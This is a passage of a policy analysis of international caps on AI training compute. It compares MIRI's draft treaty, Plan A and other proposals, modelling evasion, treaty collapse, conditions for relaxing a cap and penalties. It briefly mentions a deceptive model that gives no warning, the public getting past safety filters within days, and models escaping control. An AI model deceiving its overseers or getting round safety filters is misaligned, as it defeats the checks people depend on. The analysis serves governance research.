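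The extra evasion that would cancel the low cap's advantage is

A low cap is less safe than a respected higher one when the chance that developers evade it exceeds (open harm rate / evaded harm rate) × (chance that the danger level is between the caps / chance that it is within the evader's reach).

Here that is 0.4 × (0.07 / 0.15), or about 19 percentage points on top of the higher cap's 10%.

### Which assumptions reverse the answer

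Suppose the low cap's evasion rate is 20%. Each row below halves or doubles one input, whichever is worse for the low cap.

| Input changed | From | To | Low cap is worse if its evasion rate exceeds | Safer cap at 20% evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29% | Low |
| Chance that the danger level is below 10^24 | 1% | 2% | 26% | Low |
| Evasion rate of the higher cap | 10% | 5% | 24% | Low |
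| Harm rate of open training | 20% | 10% | 19% | Higher |
| Harm rate of evaded training | 50% | 100% | 19% | Higher |
| Chance that the danger level is within the evader's reach | 15% | 30% | 19% | Higher |
| Chance that the danger level is below 10^25.5 | 8% | 4% | 18% | Higher |

Four of the six changes each reverse the answer, but only narrowly. Two changes together reverse it clearly. If open training had a harm rate of 10% and there were only a 4% chance that the danger level was below 10^25.5, the low cap would be less safe at any evasion rate above 14%.

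The ratio of the two harm rates matters more than how high they are. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so on its view both rates should be close to 100%. Secrecy then adds almost no danger, and the low cap is safer up to an evasion rate of about 57%. Someone who trusts open developers to catch most problems, but not secret ones, might put the rates at 5% and 50% respectively. The low cap is then less safe if the evasion rate is above about 15%. People may therefore disagree about the right cap even if they agree on how many developers would evade it.

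The comparison covers only catastrophes, not the useful models that a low cap prevents, so a slightly safer low cap might still be the worse choice overall.

### Breaking the cap and reaching the danger level

The next table splits the same example by where the danger level lies, using evasion rates of 10% under the higher cap and 20% under the low one.

| Danger level | Chance | Risk under the higher cap | Risk under the low cap |
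|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 | 1% | 25% | 30% |
| 10^24 to 10^25.5 | 7% | 25% | 10% |
| 10^25.5 to 10^26 | 7% | 5% | 10% |
| Above 10^26 | 85% | 0% | 0% |

The low cap is safer only if the danger level lies between the two caps. If the danger level is below both, dangerous training is legal under either cap. If it is above both, the low cap bans only additional harmless runs, and its only added effect on safety is the extra evasion it causes. In most cases no one reaches the danger level, and the choice of cap makes no difference to safety.

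Full compliance with a cap above the danger level doesn't prevent dangerous training. If the danger level were 10^25 FLOP and every developer obeyed a cap of 10^25.5, any of them could legally train a dangerous model. With these harm rates, the risk would be 20%, the same as under the low cap with a 40% evasion rate. Inspectors could not detect this risk by checking compliance with the higher cap.

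Conversely, most ways of breaking a low cap stop far short of the danger level. In the example, every evader could reach 10^26 FLOP, but the additional evaders might be much smaller. A state able to hide half a million chips could break either cap, so it might be about as likely to cheat under both, whereas a company with a thousand chips can break only the low one. If the extra evaders reach just 10^25 FLOP, and there is a 4% chance that the danger level is below that, each percentage point of extra evasion adds far less risk than in the example.

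An open breakdown of the agreement adds much more risk. Suppose states that abandon it race each other up to 10^28 FLOP, there is a 50% chance that the danger level lies in that range, and racing has a harm rate of 30%. In each row of the table below, the low cap starts with the same advantage. It removes 1.4 percentage points of risk by ending legal training between 10^24 and 10^25.5 FLOP.

| What the stricter cap causes | Compute reached | Chance that the danger level is within reach | Harm rate | Extra chance that would cancel the low cap's advantage |
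|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden runs | 10^25 | 4% | 50% | 70 points |
| A serious secret project | 10^26 | 15% | 50% | 19 points |
| A breakdown followed by a race | 10^28 | 50% | 30% | 9 points |

A low cap could be safer than a higher one even with many small violations, but a modest rise in the chance that the agreement collapses would make it less safe. Negotiators who worry about strictness should probably worry more about the United States or China withdrawing than about a start-up with a warehouse of chips. This assumes that small evaders stay small, and they would have no reason to if the penalty were the same for every violation.

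### MIRI's reasons for a low ceiling

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they cap compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be safe, with some room for algorithms to improve. They also think setting the cap too high is a far worse mistake than setting it too low, because it risks losing everything rather than only useful technology.

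The timing of the cap also matters. If somebody trains a dangerous model before the cap takes effect, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which would take far more intrusive inspections. A model that could automate AI research would be especially troublesome, because it could find better algorithms that offset the limits on hardware.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and none had caused a catastrophe. But that record becomes less reassuring as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

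Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary enormously. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at about two to six times a year. For the danger level to drop from 10^25.5 to 10^24, it has to fall by a factor of about 32. That would take

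- five years at twofold a year,
- about three years at threefold,
- just under two years at sixfold,
- ten months at sixtyfold.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that everyone obeyed would be about as risky in three years as a cap of 10^25.5 is now, and the higher cap would become riskier too. In the example, suppose the danger level today has a 30% chance of being below 10^27 and a 40% chance of being below 10^27.5. After three years, with the same evasion and harm rates, the risk would be 8.0% under the higher cap and 5.6% under the low one. The break-even evasion rate would rise only from 29% to 32%, but the gap in risk between the caps would grow from 0.65 to 2.4 percentage points.

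Those forecasts may be too fast for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two innovations could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both grow with compute, so a developer confined to small runs would gain less. If future improvements work the same way, the danger level would fall more slowly for anyone held near 10^24 FLOP, including a small evader.

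In the very long run, even 10^24 FLOP may not be low enough. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay arguing against long pauses, uses the human brain as a guide. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a person reaches adulthood on roughly

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

If engineers matched the brain's efficiency, they could train a human-level AI within MIRI's limit for about $1 million at 2023 prices. Nobody knows how to do this, and the brain is the product of a very long period of evolution. But the possibility means that no fixed cap on this scale is certain to stay below the danger level. It is also the best argument for MIRI's proposed ban on research into better training methods. Without that ban, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

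Negotiators could instead start with a higher cap and lower it when necessary. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. But a quick procedure for lowering the cap is not much use if nobody has clear evidence that a dangerous model can be trained with less compute until someone has trained one.

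### How a leaky cap still slows people down

A cap can slow AI progress even if some people break it. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, training becomes about 15 times more effective each year. A secret project with a fixed stock of chips would benefit only from the better algorithms. At these rates, a thousandfold gain would take the open industry about two and a half years and the secret project more than six. The secret project would probably also start well behind, and it might gain less from algorithms that work best at large scale.

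In the discussion after the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one contributor guessed that heavily restricting the supply of chips could often gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms continued. A cap on each training run, with no limit on the number of chips, would probably gain less time, since developers could still use as many chips as they liked for experiments below the cap.

A lower cap also slows the developers who comply, so a training run of any given size gives a cheater a bigger lead. This matters most if the cheater is a government that wants to overpower its rivals, and less if the main danger is that the model escapes its owner's control.

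### When a slowdown collapses

A failed agreement doesn't necessarily return everyone to where they started. *Introducing Plan A* treats a collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and gives two precedents. Russia stopped participating in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. Iran had enriched uranium to about 20% before that deal and was enriching it to 60% by 2021, though it might have done so sooner without any deal.

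The collapse of a compute cap could be more dangerous if the cap was low, because chips would keep accumulating while training runs stayed small. In its first month of training, a departing state with a million H100s could produce a model using a thousand times the compute allowed by a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but only about thirty times that allowed by a cap of 10^25.5 FLOP. The model would be the same size in both cases, but under the higher cap researchers would have had years to study models much closer to it in scale, and might have found some of its problems before it was trained.

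*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that fear of this jump could make governments reluctant to end a pause, and that the jump would grow the longer they waited. The essay compares this to Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which the government meant to last three months but which became part of a permanent phase-out. A low cap could likewise remain in place longer than intended because its supporters were afraid to raise it, while its opponents became keener to leave.

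Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* tries to put figures on the danger. Under Plan A, the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while the parties held back software. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be

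5 × 5 = 25 times faster,

and in 2040 about 600 times faster. One that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks, or less than a day. A defector could also start using all the software techniques that the parties had discovered but banned. By then many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try, and each would have reason to move first.

These figures are for Plan A, which deliberately builds up compute. A training cap creates the same problem only to the extent that it lets chips pile up. The MIRI draft lets owners keep their existing chips and puts new ones under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that defied the agreement might then move too quickly for others to stop it. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. MIRI's team judged this too great a sacrifice, and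 relies instead on inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could quickly destroy the other's if the deal failed. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that a government would actually destroy its rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own, and by the late 2030s much of the economy might depend on them. Detecting a violation could also take days, which might be too long. Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which the parties stop adding chips and let software improve slowly, though it isn't sure which is safer.

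How much danger a collapsed agreement adds depends on what would have happened without one. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could not add much risk. If the risk was 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, a failed slowdown could do enormous harm. So pessimists have less to lose from trying a strict cap that might fail.

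### Is a crude cap better than none?

The Plan A co-author quoted at the start guesses that the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps, and 95% with a well-run one. By these guesses, a crude cap is still far better than no cap, but the co-author warns that a simple slowdown could turn out worse than nothing.

The gap between 95% and 50% comes from what researchers can do with the time. The harsh caps in the 50% case make no exception for safety research, because regulators can't distinguish it from research that makes AI more capable. Researchers may also learn little about large models from working on small ones. The author imagines a long slowdown before the transformer was invented, and argues that researchers would later have had to throw away most of what they learned during it. This criticism applies somewhat less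 to the MIRI draft, which would let researchers keep studying existing models larger than the cap.

The estimates for both slowdowns also assume that they last ten years, and another of the plan's authors puts the chance of a breakdown in that time at about 50%. The effect depends on what a breakdown leaves behind. If it simply returned the world to the 20% case, trying a crude cap would cost nothing in these terms. If it left only a 10% chance of a great future, the cap would need at least a 25% chance of lasting to be worth trying:

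0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%.

If a collapse left no chance at all, the cap would need a 40% chance of lasting. A 50% chance would exceed both thresholds, but a cap that many governments thought absurd might be less likely than that to last.

A crude cap could also make a better agreement harder to reach, because governments that had watched one agreement fail, or had given up a lot for one that seemed pointless, might refuse to try again. Suppose a crude cap has a 50% chance of lasting, and a collapse leaves a 10% chance of a great future. Adopting the cap then gives a 30% chance of a great future overall, while a well-run slowdown with the same odds of collapse gives 52.5%. Holding out for the well-run version is better only if the chance of getting it is above about 31%, because otherwise waiting would most likely lead to no slowdown at all.

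## How could a strict cap be made easier to accept?

Negotiators can make a low cap easier to accept, though not painless, by choosing how long it lasts, who may change it, what it exempts and what members get in return. The ozone treaty is the best evidence that such choices matter, since its limits became much stricter while nearly every country joined.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Membership has grown from about thirty governments when the treaty took effect in 1989 to almost every state today, and Finke notes that no state has withdrawn.

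The parties could tighten the limits quickly because the treaty has a special procedure for chemicals already on its list. They must first try to reach consensus, and so far they always have. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrialised ones. The new limits bind every party, including any that voted against them, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.

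The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that pays their additional costs, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. China and India had refused to join on the 1987 terms. The parties gave the fund $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money probably helped, but the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with non-parties, so staying out was becoming more expensive.

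A compute cap could copy these rules, but they might not work as well. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, but nobody has a substitute for a large training run. The case for the treaty also grew stronger as scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. If everyone obeyed a compute cap, the visible evidence would mostly suggest that the cap was unnecessary. A fund could easily pay for chip registries and inspections in poorer countries, but no fund could compensate the United States or China for giving up larger models.

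The biggest difference is that the ozone treaty started mild and became strict after countries had joined, whereas MIRI's cap would be strictest on the first day. Finke explains that governments could start mildly on ozone because the loss was slow and roughly linear. Their first step, the 1985 Vienna Convention, set no binding limits on emissions and mainly promised research. AI is improving much faster, so an AI agreement might need to start strict. Finke would put the limits in place at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

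Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their agreement, which begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full cap. The staged version would be easier to join, but inspectors would have more chips to find by the time the full cap took effect, and someone might train a dangerous model before then.

### A ceiling that rises

If the cap is due to rise, governments and companies only have to wait for larger models, which should make them less tempted to cheat or leave. Plan A relies on this effect. The AI Futures Project also expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders while the cap holds them back. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would agree partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

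The drawback of a rising cap is that it allows more progress than it seems to. Suppose the cap rises threefold a year and algorithms also improve threefold a year. The best legal model then gains as much in one year as it would from nine times the compute, and in two years as much as from 81 times. Even a fixed cap would allow a ninefold gain over those two years, unless the agreement also restricted research. A fixed cap would therefore hold back progress less than a government worried about permanent stagnation might think, and governments that fear AI should be wary of increases that look modest. Plan A tries to avoid this problem by limiting what models can do and slowing algorithmic progress.

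Someone also has to decide when the cap rises. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan explains in detail how the US and China could watch and disable each other's chips but has no procedure for settling disagreements about what to allow. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a joint ban. The critic objects that countries make agreements to get more predictability than this, and that neither country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without a procedure for settling such disagreements.

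A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The member argued that even loosely structured bargaining would be much better than the present situation, because everyone could see what everyone else was doing. That seems right compared with having no agreement, but it doesn't address the worry about getting governments to sign, because a government that already thinks the ceiling is too low will want to know how to get it raised.

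Raising both countries' ceilings together might also suit one country better than the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Parity would remove China's objection, but it would also end America's lead. The project member accepts that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal.

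Tradable permits could make a common ceiling more flexible. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in Plan A hold economic growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute. A country that thought its allowance too small could presumably buy more from one that needed less. Trading suits a limit on total compute but not a cap on each training run, because a developer that bought permission to exceed the danger level would be just as dangerous as one that cheated. Plan A puts the chance that anything like the plan happens at only 5 to 20%.

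### Conditions for raising the cap

A government might tolerate a strict cap more easily if it knew in advance what would end the cap. Finke surveyed eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has done its job. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper.
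- **Verifiability** is how easily all the parties can tell that someone has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how much freedom it leaves a state to get out if its view of AI changes.
- **Precedent** is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking is based on Finke's assumption that governments expect large economic benefits from AI and also fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The ratings below are Finke's own judgements.

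| The cap may rise when | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events justify it | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
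| The parties meet conditions they will write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

None of these conditions is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure safety, while readiness matters but is hard to measure. Finke describes one test of filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past the filters, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If the first result had been the condition for raising a cap, the parties would have raised the cap too early.

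Finke therefore recommends postponing the hard task of agreeing on conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. States could withdraw early on four months' notice.

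Whether the cap expires or continues by default determines who benefits from a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, a government that thinks the cap too strict can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock leaves the cap in place, as happened with the whaling moratorium. A government sceptical of the cap would probably sign Finke's version more readily, though one frightened of AI would trust it less.

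Finke warns that a known end date could also lead developers to spend the agreement's last years preparing for it to lapse, so the parties might need further restrictions that are harder to enforce. For example, a company that acquired 20,000 H100-equivalents a month would have 1.2 million after five years. In the first month after a cap of 10^24 FLOP expired, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,200 times the cap. If the cap had instead risen threefold a year, it would have reached 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP by then, and the same model would exceed it only about fivefold. Gradual increases are therefore safer than a single expiry date if the parties let chips accumulate, though they also permit much larger models in the meantime.

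### A body that can change the cap

Nobody knows how much compute makes training dangerous, so any cap negotiators choose may soon look wrong. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body could change the thresholds, but the United States and China could each veto the change. Through the Executive Council, the two countries would also appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss that person early. The Council could invite other parties to join its debates, but they would have no vote.

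Companies would lobby such a body. Finke expects them to put a lot of effort into satisfying any condition for relaxation, whatever its purpose, and warns that others may work to keep the agreement in place even if safe AI development becomes possible. The double veto offers some protection, because lobbyists would have to persuade both the US and Chinese governments to raise the cap. But it also makes the cap hard to raise for good reasons, and a government that knows this may refuse to join.

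One possible compromise is the ozone treaty's voting rule, which prevents any single country from blocking a change to the timetable. It would suit the many countries without large AI developers by giving them some influence over the cap. But neither great power is likely to let a majority of other states decide how large a model it may train, and an agreement without those two powers would achieve little. The ozone parties also faced less pressure to weaken their limits, because companies selling substitutes gained from tighter ones.

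### Caps that wait for a warning

A government that doubts the danger gives up very little by agreeing to a cap that applies only if something alarming happens. Most AI experts in the survey mentioned earlier supported this kind of conditional pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 proposal that cited the survey, would have developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause and tell the others, which would also pause until they had suitable precautions. In 2025 Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a treaty with a similar design. Developers training above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could halt their work if it judged the risks unacceptable.

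The cap might then take effect too late. At the growth rates given earlier, training becomes about fifteen times more effective each year. If governments took six months to confirm a warning, agree on a response and enforce it, training would become about four times more effective in that time. The warning therefore has to come from a model well below the danger level. A deceptive model might give no warning.

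Governments would also argue about whether the warning was real. The critic of Plan A argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas the equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, announcing that an attack may have begun. Counting accidents would be more objective, but Finke points out that someone who wanted restrictions to continue could deliberately cause some. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Such a count would be a poor trigger because it depends on how many criminals use AI as well as on how dangerous new models are.

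A treaty could shorten the delay by setting up the chip registry and inspections at the start and leaving only the cap for later. But governments would then have to accept the intrusive part before they had proof that they needed it, and getting them to agree to that may be nearly as hard as negotiating a cap.

### Exceptions and benefits for members

The MIRI draft allows its technical body to make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Some training runs for these activities could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Others, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would be approved unless there was a reason to refuse. A hospital group or carmaker that might otherwise lobby against the agreement could then accept it, and researchers would have a legal way to study problems that don't appear in small models.

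For ordinary supervised training, a developer must show the technical body all its training code and data in advance and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be physically present and give written permission. If similar conditions applied to the exceptions, each country could hold up the other's medical research, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

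Exceptions can also become loopholes, as they did with Japan's research whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic hunt were not for the purposes of scientific research, but Japan started a new research programme there the next year. Exceptions worked better under the ozone treaty, which required industrialised countries to give up the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005 except for uses the parties approved as critical. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to about 37% of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, but by 2016 they had shrunk to less than 1%.

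One important difference is that each whaling country issued its own research permits, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty reviewed pesticide exemptions together, and alternatives to the pesticide kept improving. The MIRI draft follows the ozone model, because either member of the Executive Council can veto an exception. But inspectors can measure a pesticide more easily than they can judge the purpose of a training run. A model trained on medical research might also become good at designing pathogens or at programming.

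Members would also get benefits unavailable to outsiders. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or operate the kinds of chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Plan A offers other countries data centres on their own territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and nearly every state joined.

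Sharing can also help countries that cheat. India, which never joined that treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Access to computing is easier to withdraw, because the chips can stay in a supervised building while members use them remotely. But depending on remote access may deter some governments. Friedman suggests that Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI from an international consortium, because the consortium might expose their research and weaken the Communist Party's hold on power.

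### Penalties that grow with the violation

If penalties rise with the amount of excess compute, a developer who has broken the cap still has a reason not to go much further. Such penalties should also make a strict cap less frightening to join, since an honest mistake would not ruin a company. The MIRI draft only partly follows this approach. It presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP has the same legal status as one of 10^27. But enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would become harsher depending on what the violator was doing.

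The objection is that the penalty for small violations may be too low. In the earlier example, the expected penalty was $200 million for every factor of ten above the cap, so exceeding the cap by 20% would cost only about $16 million, which a large company might treat as a fee. A fixed minimum plus a charge that rises with the excess would be better, with a discount for developers who report their own mistakes. Inspectors would still have to measure the excess, and a developer could dispute their estimate or claim that one long run was several short ones.

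Legal liability is another way to make a developer's costs grow. The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describe a strict liability regime for very advanced AI, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. This might make companies more cautious without requiring agreement on how great the danger is. It would do little about the worst cases, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

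### Limiting the share of compute used for research

A different kind of limit would let companies keep their chips and sell as much AI as they liked, but restrict how much of their compute they could use to make AI more capable. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), both co-authors of Plan A, proposed this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their example is a company that uses about two-thirds of its compute to improve its models.

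| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each company would log everything that runs on its chips, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge whether it had classed them fairly.

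This should be easier for a large AI company to accept than a cap on each run, because the company could earn money from the chips it moved out of research. It would be worse for a start-up with few customers, or for a secret government project, which has none.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This is consistent with the project's earlier estimate that cutting research compute tenfold makes an explosion six times slower. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, which would make an explosion about three times slower. One that would have taken six months would take about nineteen, or about a year longer.

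The obvious way to cheat is to call capabilities research something else. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of the term, and they would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In a supplement, Dean and Larsen argue that companies determined to get round a slowdown could defeat the basic auditing method, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company with a 15% limit could use 21%, which is 40% more than it should. Companies might also do some of the research on someone else's chips.

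A limit on the share of chips used for research also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If a company's stock tripled every year, 15% of it would, after about sixteen months, be as many chips as 66% of the original stock. The limit also doesn't restrict the size of any one training run. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 150,000 of them for research and train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, which is 150 times MIRI's ceiling. Larsen and Dean think the year gained would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's.
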